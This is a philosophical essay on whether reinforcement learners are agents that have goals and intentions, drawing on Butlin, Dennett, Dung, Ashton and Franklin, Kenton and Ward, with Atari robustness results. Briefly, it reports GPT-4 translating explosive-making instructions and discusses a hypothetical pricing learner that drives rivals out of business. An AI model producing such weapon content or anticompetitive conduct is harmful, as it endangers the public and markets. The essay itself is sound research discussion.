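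A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks something and causes a response, but an engineer set up the connection between state and response. Evolution set it up in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dretske excludes both because he requires the connection to come from learning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when design and evolution don't. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of argument, but admits that it is unsatisfying to defend it only by saying that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents.

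The Q-learner in the walk to B seems to meet Dretske's conditions. It has an internal state that occurs when it is at A, and it learns to walk when in that state. Suppose the state occurred just as often at another place, where waiting also gave a reward of 0.5 but walking led to no reward. The entry for walking would average about 0.45, half of 0.9, and the learner would come to prefer waiting. So the learner walks partly because its state is a reliable sign of A, as Dretske requires.

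But the state indicates only that the learner is at A. On Dretske's account, the learner has something like a thought about where it is, but not the thought about where walking leads that Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion requires.

Butlin's own objection is that the account admits too much. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training it receives an image, assigns a probability to each category, and then receives the correct label, which an algorithm uses to adjust its connections. Eventually some internal pattern goes with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserved that link because the pattern went with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets the same conditions as the bird, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. (Dretske would not have welcomed the result. He held that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible,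 because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.)

### Learning from what happens next

AlexNet's answers have no effect on which image it sees next, and the feedback after each image specifies the right answer to that image. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, and its action helps to determine the situation it will face next. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations where more reward is available. Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces it because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode of this kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

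1. An agent has goals, and whether a system has goals depends on how its outputs came about.
2. A system has goals if its outputs come from a process that includes learning, uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes.
3. Reinforcement learning, with or without a model, is such a process. Training on labelled examples isn't.
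4. So reinforcement learners are agents, and classifiers such as AlexNet are not.

The first premise depends on a distinction between goals and functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts spread by pumping it, but a heart is not an agent. Butlin thinks learning can create functions much as natural selection does, by preserving whatever has the right effects, so a classifier's connections can have functions too. But goals belong to whole systems, because it is the whole system that interacts with its surroundings through a sequence of outputs.

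The account gives clear verdicts on several kinds of system.

| System | Agent, according to Butlin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner or DQN | Yes | Credit for a reward passes back to the actions that led to it |
| Learner that builds a model and searches it | Yes | It chooses actions for their later results |
| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | No | It has learned nothing |
| Learner that chooses among slot machines | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
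| Network trained to copy a reinforcement learner | No | Its own training ignored the effects of its outputs |

Butlin's definition of an agent differs substantially from Friston and colleagues' definition of an intentional system. If a programmer wrote in both the model and the end state, the planner could be intentional by Friston and colleagues' definition without being an agent by Butlin's. A Q-learner would meet Butlin's definition but not Friston and colleagues'.

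The slot-machine case is harder to accept. If the walk to B were replaced by a lever that gave a reward of 0.9 at once, the Q-learner would learn the same value and make the same choice. A rat choosing between two levers that deliver food immediately faces much the same problem, and few people would say that it had stopped being an agent. Butlin could reply that the rat's way of learning can also handle longer chains of actions, even when the experiment doesn't require it. That seems right, but the same reply would apply to a Q-learner choosing between slot machines.

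Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, a model-free method that waits until an episode ends, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages these totals. After one walk that ends in food, it would assign walking from A a value of 0.9 without looking up an entry for B. Butlin admits that this method's sensitivity to the effects of actions is even less explicit than a Q-learner's. The only information it uses about B is the reward that followed B, so premise 2 must allow "information" in a very weak sense.

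The learner's goal is also unclear. Haas quotes the reward hypothesis of the textbook writers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on which all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. If the hypothesis is right, the learner's goal is reward, and saying that it goes to B "for the food" adds something that isn't in its table. Butlin likewise defines the goal by its contribution to reward, but says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to behave in a goal-directed rather than a habitual way. His argument gives the Q-learner a standard by which its behaviour succeeds or fails, but most people understand acting on purpose to involve more than that.

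### Why should looking ahead make the difference?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, a paper that appeared in print in 2024, assumes that there are several forms of agency. He grants artificial reinforcement learners minimal agency, but goes further for those that use a model to search forward, which he says can reasonably be described as acting for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, quotes the central step, which is that these systems represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions". The argument can be set out like this:

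1. A system acts for a reason if it represents a fact that favours an action, given its goals, and acts on the basis of that fact.
2. Facts about where an action leads can favour the action.
3. A learner that searches forward with a model represents such facts and uses them to choose.
4. So it acts for reasons.

The planner's reason for walking would be that it leads to B, where there is food. This argument doesn't show that the Q-learner lacks reasons unless we also assume that the Q-learner represents no fact in favour of walking. That assumption can be challenged, because its entry of 0.9 arguably represents the fact that walking will bring a return of 0.9, which favours walking. Similarly, a diner who chooses a restaurant by its star rating, knowing nothing about the menu, has a reason for the choice.

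The better defence of Butlin's position is that the Q-learner can use its number in only one way. A planner that stores the fact "walking leads to B" can use it in favour of walking when B has food and against walking when a predator is waiting there. The Q-learner's entry of 0.9 favours walking whatever B now contains, because the learner has already combined the facts about the route with the value of the food and kept only the result.

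This defence supports the claim that an agent must store facts separately from values, but not that it must search forward through a model. A learner with a successor representation also stores them separately, and it stops walking as soon as the food becomes worthless, without any search. By premise 1, it acts for a reason as much as the planner does, at least when only the value of an outcome has changed. Forward search then seems to be one way of acting for reasons, perhaps the most flexible, but not a requirement.

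*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post, discusses a case that supports the same conclusion. One game-player uses the rules to search for the best move, and another looks up its move in a table. They play identically as long as the rules stay the same, though the first seems more driven by a goal. If someone showed both players new rules, only the first could use them. Search matters because of what it lets a system do in situations it hasn't met.

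Dung rejects the argument on different grounds. He thinks Butlin has described goal-directed control, which psychologists distinguish from habit, and that philosophers usually require more than that for acting for reasons. Parts of a person's brain calculate the likely results of arm movements, but the person can't reflect on those calculations or experience them, and it would be odd to call them the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether less would be enough.

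His example of the arm is a good objection to premise 1 as it stands. But if acting for reasons required reflection, two-year-olds who avoid a picture because it used to start a cartoon they are tired of probably wouldn't be acting for reasons either. It seems more natural to say that they have a reason but can't yet examine it. A planner's ability to search forward doesn't show whether it is in the same position as these children or is more like the system that moves the arm.

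### When does it help to speak of wants?

Dennett's own approach avoids these questions about internal facts. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is a useful way to predict, understand or control its behaviour. He calls treating a system this way the intentional stance. For example, we can anticipate a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen, without knowing anything about its code. Dung adopts this view for the simplest kind of goals. He adds that the behavioural patterns that support ascribing these goals are objective, so whether a system has them does not depend on who is observing it. A pocket calculator has no such goals because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

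A trained Q-learner easily passes the test of the intentional stance in a stable world, because we can correctly predict that it will walk to B by assuming that it wants the food and knows the way. But if the food goes bad, as in the devaluation example, then after one disappointing trip the learner rates B at half its old value and still rates the walk there as highly as before. To keep using the intentional stance, we would have to ascribe two conflicting beliefs to the learner, and it becomes easier to explain its behaviour by describing its table of learned values.

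The same kind of prediction can fail for animals. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) describes an experiment in which Wilsson played beavers recordings of running water through loudspeakers. The beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. The experiment suggests that a beaver building a dam is trying to get rid of a noise, although it seems to want to hold back water.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations*, an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, offers a rule for such cases. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to want the fly and to know how to get it. Bennett thinks we should stop talking of wanting if one simple mechanism makes the tongue move when a fly is near, and keep doing so if thousands of different mechanisms produce the pattern. In between, he considers such talk permissible but not very good. The learner in the walk to B fails this test,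 because comparing 0.9 with 0.5 explains everything it does at A. A learner with a large table is harder to judge, because the separate entries for every situation and action look like many mechanisms, but the learner uses the same rule to read every entry.

### From trial and error to trial in the head

Dennett also ranks creatures by how they find good behaviour, in a scheme he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which natural selection tests. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat the ones that inborn reinforcers strengthen. Popperian creatures first test their options in an inner environment that holds information about the outer one. The philosopher Karl Popper said this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow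 tools from their culture, especially words.

Model-free learners look Skinnerian and model-based learners look Popperian, a difference that matters most in practice when a mistake is fatal. A Q-learner can learn that a ledge is dangerous only by going over it, whereas a planner whose model includes the ledge and the effects of falling can rule out the step without taking it.

The match isn't exact. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett calls his creatures "cartoons" and describes some cases between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. He suggests that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by an immediate feeling, so that some options have a bad "smell" before the creature tries them. Rats, for example, learn to avoid a food if they fall ill just once after tasting it. Dennett considers this ability a crude substitute for a model because it is easily fooled.

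A Q-value resembles one of these smells. The learner can use it to judge an option before acting, without any picture of what the option leads to. In a plain table, the ranking reflects only actions the learner has tried in that exact situation. A DQN's estimates can also carry over to screens it hasn't seen. If it has often lost points by standing under a falling missile, it may give a low value to standing still on a new screen and move away, avoiding a mistake it never made in that situation. A network's trained connections might even count as an inner environment under Dennett's loose 1994 description, which requires only a structure that usually favours the actions the world would reward. But he also writes of "surrogate actions", which suggests that the creature tries something out internally, and a DQN's design includes no such step.

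In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974), Dennett argued that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming it elsewhere, such as in a clever controller inside the head. He took natural selection as the model of a theory that avoids this. In 2018 he still held that any account of learning must include something like selection if it is not to assume what it should explain. The law of effect, the principle that actions with good results become more frequent, is selection of this kind. If Dennett is right, learning by reward can help explain purposes even if a creature that learns only this way has none of its own.

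### Five dimensions of agency

Dung doubts that a single line between agents and other things could serve every purpose people have for it. He proposes five dimensions, each scored separately. Goal-directedness begins with reliably seeking some states and avoiding others, and at a high level requires separate knowledge of outcomes and values, which habits lack. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at a higher level, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's first paper, and increases with how far ahead a system can plan. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

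By Dung's criteria, three familiar systems would come out roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Q-table learner in a simulated maze | DQN playing Atari | Learner that searches its own model of a simulated maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | High |
| Autonomy | Starts its own moves, and learns from experience | Same | Same |
| Efficacy | Low, since its world is virtual | Low | Low |
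| Planning | Minimal | Minimal | Higher, depending on how far it searches |
| Intentionality | None | No evidence of any | Perhaps beliefs, but no sign of reflection |

Having a model of its environment makes a system more goal-directed and better at planning, and may give it some of what it needs for intentionality, but doesn't increase its autonomy or efficacy. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The planner in the last column therefore has more agency than the Q-learner. But if a model-free program controlled a robot in a real warehouse without supervision, it would rank above the planner in efficacy and below it in goal-directedness and planning, so neither would have more agency overall.

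Dung gives a DQN a minimal score for planning because it has learned to give up reward now for more reward later, although it never plans in the computer scientist's sense. He also gives every living thing minimal goal-directedness, including the bacteria that active inference theorists call merely reflexive. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether model-free learners are agents disappears once each side says which dimension it means. Intentionality and the top level of goal-directedness remain in dispute.

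### When the learning stops

Engineers often train a system until it performs well enough and then stop updating it. Suppose they freeze the learner from the walk-to-B example when its entries are 0.9 for walking, 0.5 for waiting and 1 for "go", and the food then disappears for good. It will keep walking to B on every trial.

In his 2022 paper, Butlin considers two views of a learner that engineers have frozen so that it can no longer learn. If being an agent means being able to learn instrumental behaviour, the learner stopped being an agent when it was frozen. If it means producing outputs that have the right kind of history, the learner is still an agent. Butlin prefers the second view, which also implies that a learner becomes an agent gradually, as training comes to explain more of what it does. Abel and colleagues object that the field treats learning as finding a solution when it should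 treat it as adaptation. Their position fits better with the first view, because a frozen learner has found a solution but no longer adapts.

The frozen learner's history explains why its endless walks seem to be a mistake. It was shaped to obtain reward and now fails to, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood but fails at it. Without some such standard, the walks would be movements like any others.

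Being unable to learn can't by itself stop something from acting for reasons. A person who no longer forms lasting memories can go to the fridge for milk, see that there is none and look elsewhere. A frozen planner could do something similar if its input showed that the food was gone, because it would still have its stored facts and values. The frozen Q-learner has nothing left that refers to the food. The engineers could even delete the reward function without changing any later choice. During training, reward corrected the learner's behaviour, and in a plain sense the behaviour was for something, but that correction stopped when the learner was frozen.

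The frozen Q-learner in the earlier maze still has what Dung calls minimal goal-directedness, which means seeking the same state from many starting points and recovering from disturbances. Placed in any square, it would take the shortest route to the exit, as long as the exit had not moved. In that sense it has a goal, but the goal is to reach a place, and the learner would keep pursuing it long after the place had stopped being worth reaching.

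Copying makes Butlin's reliance on history harder to defend. Suppose one engineer copies the frozen table to a second machine, and another trains a new network on examples labelled with the table's choices until it always makes the same ones. Butlin denies that the trained imitation is an agent, because its own training took no account of where actions lead, but copying a file takes no account of that either. If the copied table is an agent because its numbers come from a history of reward, the imitation's behaviour comes from that history too, through the examples. Neither machine will ever learn again, and the two will always act alike. Their different origins may explain how each came to behave as it does, but it is hard to see why only one of them should now have a goal.

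## Can an agent that does not plan intend what it brings about?

Nobody intends everything they cause. Someone who drives to work intends to get there, but not to wear down the tyres. So even if a Q-learner is an agent, as Butlin argues, it may not intend any of the results of its actions.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that model-free learners can have intentions. Part of their interest is legal. Fraud usually requires an intent to deceive, and competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. If algorithms could never intend anything, courts could not apply such rules to what algorithms do. That is a reason to want a definition of intent that covers algorithms, but it doesn't show that any algorithm meets such a definition.

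### From fast thinking to intention

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided human thought into a fast, effortless System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Ashton and Franklin liken planning with a model to System 2 and a trained model-free policy to System 1, since the policy looks up an action for the current state without reflection. They also cite Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which an experienced person recognises a situation and repeats what they did before.

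They then argue that fast, unreflective action can be intentional. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people often act intentionally without deliberating first, and Schlosser agrees in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*. Schlosser cites an estimate that people consciously control only about 5% of their behaviour. On that estimate, little of what people do would be intentional if intention required conscious control.

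Ashton and Franklin see the elements of intention in the algorithm itself. The reward function is something like a desire because it determines which outcomes count as good. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that tend to bring about those outcomes, so the trained agent acts as it does because such actions have had good results in the past.

The comparison with System 1 answers the objection that an agent can't intend anything unless it deliberates. It doesn't by itself show that a Q-learner has intentions, because a person who acts quickly usually has beliefs and desires in the background, and a Q-learner may not. Ashton and Franklin also warn that psychologists disagree about what defines the two systems and whether they are separate. A policy that works by looking up actions doesn't have to come from model-free learning either, since a planner can store its conclusions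 and look them up later.

The law offers a partial parallel in defendants who lose self-control after provocation. They react in a System 1 way, and in some murder cases this reduces their guilt without removing it. But courts have acquitted people who did something in their sleep, because they were unaware of what they were doing. Ashton and Franklin consider whether model-free learners are more like the sleepers, and so perhaps unable to act intentionally. The law on provocation can't settle that, because it concerns people, whose ability to form intentions is not in doubt.

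### Wanting, believing and acting on a belief

Ashton and Franklin take their main definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On his definition, a person intends an outcome of their action if they want the outcome, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. We can apply this to the learner in the walk-to-B example, with getting the food as the outcome, once its values have settled at 0.9 for walking and 0.5 for waiting.

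The reward function, which assigns 1 to the food, is the closest thing here to a desire for it, but it is part of the training program, which is separate from the learner. The learner's table contains only the values that training produced, and those would be the same if water replaced the food and earned the same reward. If the learner wants anything, it wants reward in general rather than food in particular.

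It is harder to show that the learner has a belief. It would have to believe that walking might bring food, but its entry for walking predicts only an amount of reward, not food. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that "belief" may be too strong a word for this. The word would fit a learner that stores only a policy even less well, because a high probability of walking doesn't predict reward or anything else.

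The Q-learner best satisfies the requirement that an agent act because of its belief. Lowering its Q-value for walking to 0.4 would make it wait, so that value clearly controls what it does. It therefore meets Duff's definition if we count a Q-value as a belief about returns and the intended outcome is "a high return", but not if the intended outcome is food.

That difference matters in law because courts ask about concrete outcomes. Suppose a shop's pricing program uses Q-learning, with profit as its reward, and trains in a simulated market. It learns to sell below cost while a rival is open, because rivals then tend to close and later profits rise. The low price has a high value only because rivals closed during training, but the program stores a forecast of profit and has no belief that low prices make rivals close.

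Ashton and Franklin also discuss a definition by the psychologists Quillien and German that doesn't mention belief. Under this definition, people judge an outcome intentional to the extent that it happened because the agent wanted it. If food had been worthless during training, the learner would not have walked to B and found it, so getting the food depended on the reward that stands in for wanting it. This may help explain why people readily apply words like "deceive" to algorithms, as they did in a study by Markus Kneer that Ashton and Franklin cite. But the definition describes how people use the word "intentionally", so it doesn't show whether they are right to apply it to a Q-learner.

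### Failure and disappointment

Duff also proposed a test for separating intended results from side effects. A result is intended if the agent would have failed in what it was doing if the result had not occurred. By this test, a commuter who drives to work intends to reach the office but not to wear down her tyres, because she would not have failed if they showed no wear.

For agents with value functions, Ashton and Franklin suggest a version based on disappointment, which occurs when an outcome falls short of the value the agent expected. Disappointment in this sense need not involve feeling. In Q-learning, disappointment is a negative prediction error. The table shows the prediction error in four cases where the learner reaches B and takes the action "go", which it values at 1.

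| What the learner finds | Reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Food worth 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Water worth 1, but no food | 1 | 0 |
| Food worth 1 and a shock worth −1 | 0 | −1 |

The error measures a shortfall in reward, whatever the cause. It is zero when water replaces the food and negative when the food arrives along with a shock, so it doesn't identify food as the intended outcome. The learner in *Reward Bases* has a separate value for each type of reward. When such a learner found water, it would have an error of −1 for food and +1 for water, so the test could identify food as the intended outcome.

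Disappointment also differs from failure when success is unlikely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) summarises Ashton's earlier list of requirements for a legal definition of intent, which says that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely. A gunman who takes a shot with a 1% chance of hitting, and misses, has plainly failed. If a Q-learner had learned the value of the same shot, with a hit worth 1, that value would be about 0.01, and a miss would produce an error of only −0.01. The test would barely register the failure, even though the aim of the shot was to hit the target.

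The test also stops working when training ends, because a frozen learner no longer calculates prediction errors. Duff's own question still makes sense then, but we can answer it only if we know what the learner was trained for.

### Where human habits get their intentions

Davidson's example of unreflective action is a cook who adds spice to a stew. Davidson says the cook acts intentionally because he has beliefs and desires from which he could have reasoned that the action was desirable, "had he been aware of them and had the time". More time would not help the Q-learner much, because its table would support the conclusion that walking is worth more than waiting, but no conclusion about food.

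Schlosser thinks even Davidson's condition is incomplete. We accept that the absent-minded cook acts intentionally partly because we assume he has added spice many times before, sometimes with a conscious intention to improve the taste. Schlosser calls a habitual action "derivatively intentional" if the habit grew out of actions the person performed with a conscious intention, or if the person later consciously endorsed it. The person must also still be able to call the intention to mind and still be willing to endorse it. A driver who takes the usual turning to work without noticing meets these conditions.

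Schlosser contrasts this with someone who has picked up a social stereotype from their surroundings. Meeting a member of the group may trigger rude behaviour without the person's awareness. If the person never consciously intended to behave this way, Schlosser says the rudeness is not intentional, even if it is directed at a goal. (He notes that researchers have had trouble repeating some of the experiments that suggest people pursue goals unconsciously.)

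Ashton and Franklin report that Schlosser requires a past conscious intention, and human habits often have that kind of origin. *Habits in Dual Process Models* says they form when people repeat an action in the same setting while pursuing a goal, until the setting alone triggers the action, as being at the cinema can trigger eating popcorn. A Q-learner's habits do not start this way. Its first walks to B were forced, and in other settings they might have been random. An engineer may have consciously intended it to find food, but that intention was the engineer's, so nothing in Q-learning meets Schlosser's requirement.

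Schlosser accepts that a response can be intentional even if a cue triggers it directly, without activating any representation of a goal, provided that the habit has the right history. The lack of a model is therefore not what disqualifies an agent, and a planner that had never had a conscious intention would fail his test too. He supports Ashton and Franklin's claim that intentional action needn't involve planning at the time, but his requirement about the habit's history rules out their example.

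Other theories of habit have weaker requirements. Felletti describes one view on which habitual actions are intentional because the agent guides or controls them, and another on which they are actions but not intentional ones. On the first view, a trained Q-learner might act intentionally, because it gets back on course when it is pushed off course in a maze it knows.

Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that some actions have a purpose even though the agent is unaware of the reasons for them. People who run for a departing bus may not know whether they hope to reach it in time or hope that the driver will see them and wait. Butterfill thinks infants, dogs and rats act purposefully without ever being able to reflect on their reasons.

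To explain such actions, he draws on philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, who look to an action's function. For Millikan, roughly, the reason for an action is whatever made earlier actions of that kind succeed. The presence of food at B would then be a reason for the Q-learner's walk, although food doesn't appear in the table. This is probably the most promising philosophical support for Ashton and Franklin, because it allows the history of training, rather than a belief, to explain the walk.

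But Butterfill's explanations begin with an intention. In his main example, Ashwin *intends* to cheer Sarah up, and the function of buying lilies explains why buying them is a sensible way to do it. Butterfill also treats learned responses to stimuli as a different kind of behaviour, which associations explain without appeal to purpose. Someone who thinks the Q-learner only has associations could accept everything Butterfill says about function and still deny that the Q-learner has intentions.

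### Intentions as commitments

On Duff's definition, to intend something is to want it and act on a belief about how to get it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intention is a separate kind of mental state that, unlike desire alone, commits a person to a course of action and shapes later planning. For example, someone who decides on Monday to visit a friend on Saturday stops weighing up whether to go, starts looking at trains, and turns down other invitations for that day.

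A Q-learner makes no such commitments. In each state it compares the values of the available actions again, and having chosen to walk at A has no effect on its choice at B. It follows a steady course only because its values are steady. If an option with a higher value in the table appeared halfway, the agent would take it immediately.

Many planners lack commitments too. Friston and colleagues' agents make a new plan after every step, so nothing commits them to the rest of a path. They may well stay on it, but only the intended state that the modeller specified carries over to the next step.

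*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, uses model-based reinforcement learning to criticise Bratman. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation, and that the agent then moves from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract points out that a model-based learner has to simulate the means to work out what an end is worth, so it chooses both together. The criticism seems right about how such a learner chooses, though people might still need commitments for other purposes, such as coordinating with a friend who is expecting them. Either way, it doesn't help show that a Q-learner can intend, because it replaces Bratman's account with one that defines planning as simulation in a model, which a Q-learner doesn't have.

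A programmer could give a model-free learner a limited form of commitment by letting it choose among whole routines, such as "go to the kitchen", and making it finish each one before choosing again. The learner would then stick to a choice without a model. However, Bratman thinks commitments matter because they lead an agent to work out the means for itself and to avoid choices that conflict with what it has already settled on, and this learner would still do neither.

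### Would the agent have acted differently?

Some machine learning researchers define agency and intention by how a system would respond to changes in the world, so that they can test for both by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions.

Their simplest example is a mouse standing on the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. If the experimenters swap the probabilities for the cheese, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, left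 becomes better. A mouse that finds out about the change, perhaps over repeated trials, will switch to left. A rock that happens to be big enough to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

The mouse can learn about the change by trial and error, so the definition doesn't require a model, but it does require something that can still adapt. Kenton and colleagues say that the process of training by reinforcement learning is an agent, while the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays fixed when its actions start to have different effects. They count a thermostat as an agent only when the process that created it is included. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

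The same reasoning applies to the walk to B. Suppose walking from A now leads to an empty room, where the trial ends.

| System | What happens after the change | Agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner that is still learning | One walk lowers its value for walking from 0.9 to 0.45, and then it waits | Yes |
| Frozen Q-learner | It keeps walking | No |
| Frozen Q-learner together with its training process | Retraining produces a table that favours waiting | Yes |
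| Planner that learns of the change | It waits at once | Yes |

In a related concession, Ashton and Franklin allow that intent may belong only to the policy together with the environment that trained it. This fits Kenton and colleagues' view that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, but it would mean that a learner has no intentions of its own once training is finished, which is when people usually encounter it.

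Even within a learner, it can be unclear which part is the agent. In actor-critic methods such as A2C, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats these as two agents with different goals. The critic adapts when the world changes, but its goal is to make accurate estimates, while the actor's goal is to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The system appears to be trying to influence the world to get reward, as common sense suggests, only when Kenton and colleagues describe the two together as a single agent.

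### Which outcomes explain the choice?

Ward and colleagues use the same approach to identify particular intentions. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

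At A, walking is worth 0.9 and waiting 0.5. If waiting also brought the same food after the same delay, it would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which is more than walking, so the food is an intended outcome. Suppose a bell also rings whenever the learner reaches B. If waiting were guaranteed to ring the bell too, it would still be worth 0.5, less than walking, so the bell is a side effect. We can therefore use this definition to tell that the learner intended the food, whereas the prediction error showed only a shortfall in reward.

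The calculation needs a causal model, though, and the Q-learner doesn't have one. Ward and colleagues' main definition uses the agent's beliefs about what causes what, since people don't intend results they had no idea they could cause. For systems whose beliefs are hard to examine, they offer a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change and switches only when it gains by switching.

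A frozen Q-learner falls far short of that ideal. If we change the world so that waiting also brings food, it still walks, so by the behavioural test it does not intend to get the food. If we retrain it in the changed world, it learns to wait, and by the same test it does intend to get the food. Its Q-table is the same at the start of both cases, so the result depends entirely on whether retraining counts as something the agent does.

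Ward and colleagues seem to have a counterexample in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In earlier experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, these agents ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained with the coin in many places went to wherever it was. Neither kind was retrained between levels, and Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second kind intended to get the coin.

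The experiment is good evidence about what the two kinds of agent had learned to pursue, but it is less clear that the agents that followed the coin changed their *policy*, as the definition requires. A fixed policy can also produce a different action when the coin is somewhere else. If that counts as adaptation, a thermostat also adapts when it stops heating a room that the sun has warmed, and we would have to say that it intends the room to be warm. If it doesn't count, no frozen network has intentions by this test, however flexibly it behaves.

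Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4, a language model, translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive in the added text may have changed what the model recognised in the request, or how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. A researcher who alters an environment to hold one outcome fixed may similarly change something else that affects the agent.

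Applied carefully, the test could still help with the pricing program. An investigator could retrain it in a simulated market where rivals close on the same dates whatever it charges. If it then learned to keep its prices high, that would be strong evidence that its earlier low prices had been a way of forcing rivals to close, even though it had no belief about them. But Ashton and Franklin say that the law considers the actor's state of mind at the time of the act. Once trained, the program in the shop would have charged the low price even if the rival had been about to close anyway.

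## Can planning arise in a network trained without a model?

A pricing program that looks up its choices in a table has no belief about its rivals, but one that uses a large neural network might, because "model-free" describes how engineers train the network, not what the network learns to represent. If working out the consequences of its actions would earn the network more reward, training could produce connections that do this. To find out whether training has done so, researchers have to test trained networks and examine what happens inside them.

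### Altered games

The evidence against foresight comes mostly from testing trained networks on slightly altered games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a model-free actor-critic method, on the standard game and then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect for the objects on the screen and plans by working back from a reward. The table gives average scores per game.

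| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that reappears in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on the standard game, so most of the changes did little harm to its score. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how far its score fell. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later researchers typically used, so it may not have played well to begin with.

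Another of their tests avoids this problem. They trained both systems on a version with randomly mixed colours of brick, six of which earned a point and two of which lost one. Once scores stopped improving, they put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8. A3C did not favour either side, and averaged 1.6 with the object data and −3.8 without it.

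Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested newer methods on a wider range of games. They altered Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play, mostly to make the games easier or to change only their appearance. Each network had trained on the original game, usually for 200 million frames, and could not learn during the test. The table gives typical scores for DQN, PPO and IMPALA (an actor-critic method built to train on many machines at once) before and after some of the changes.

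| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
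| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

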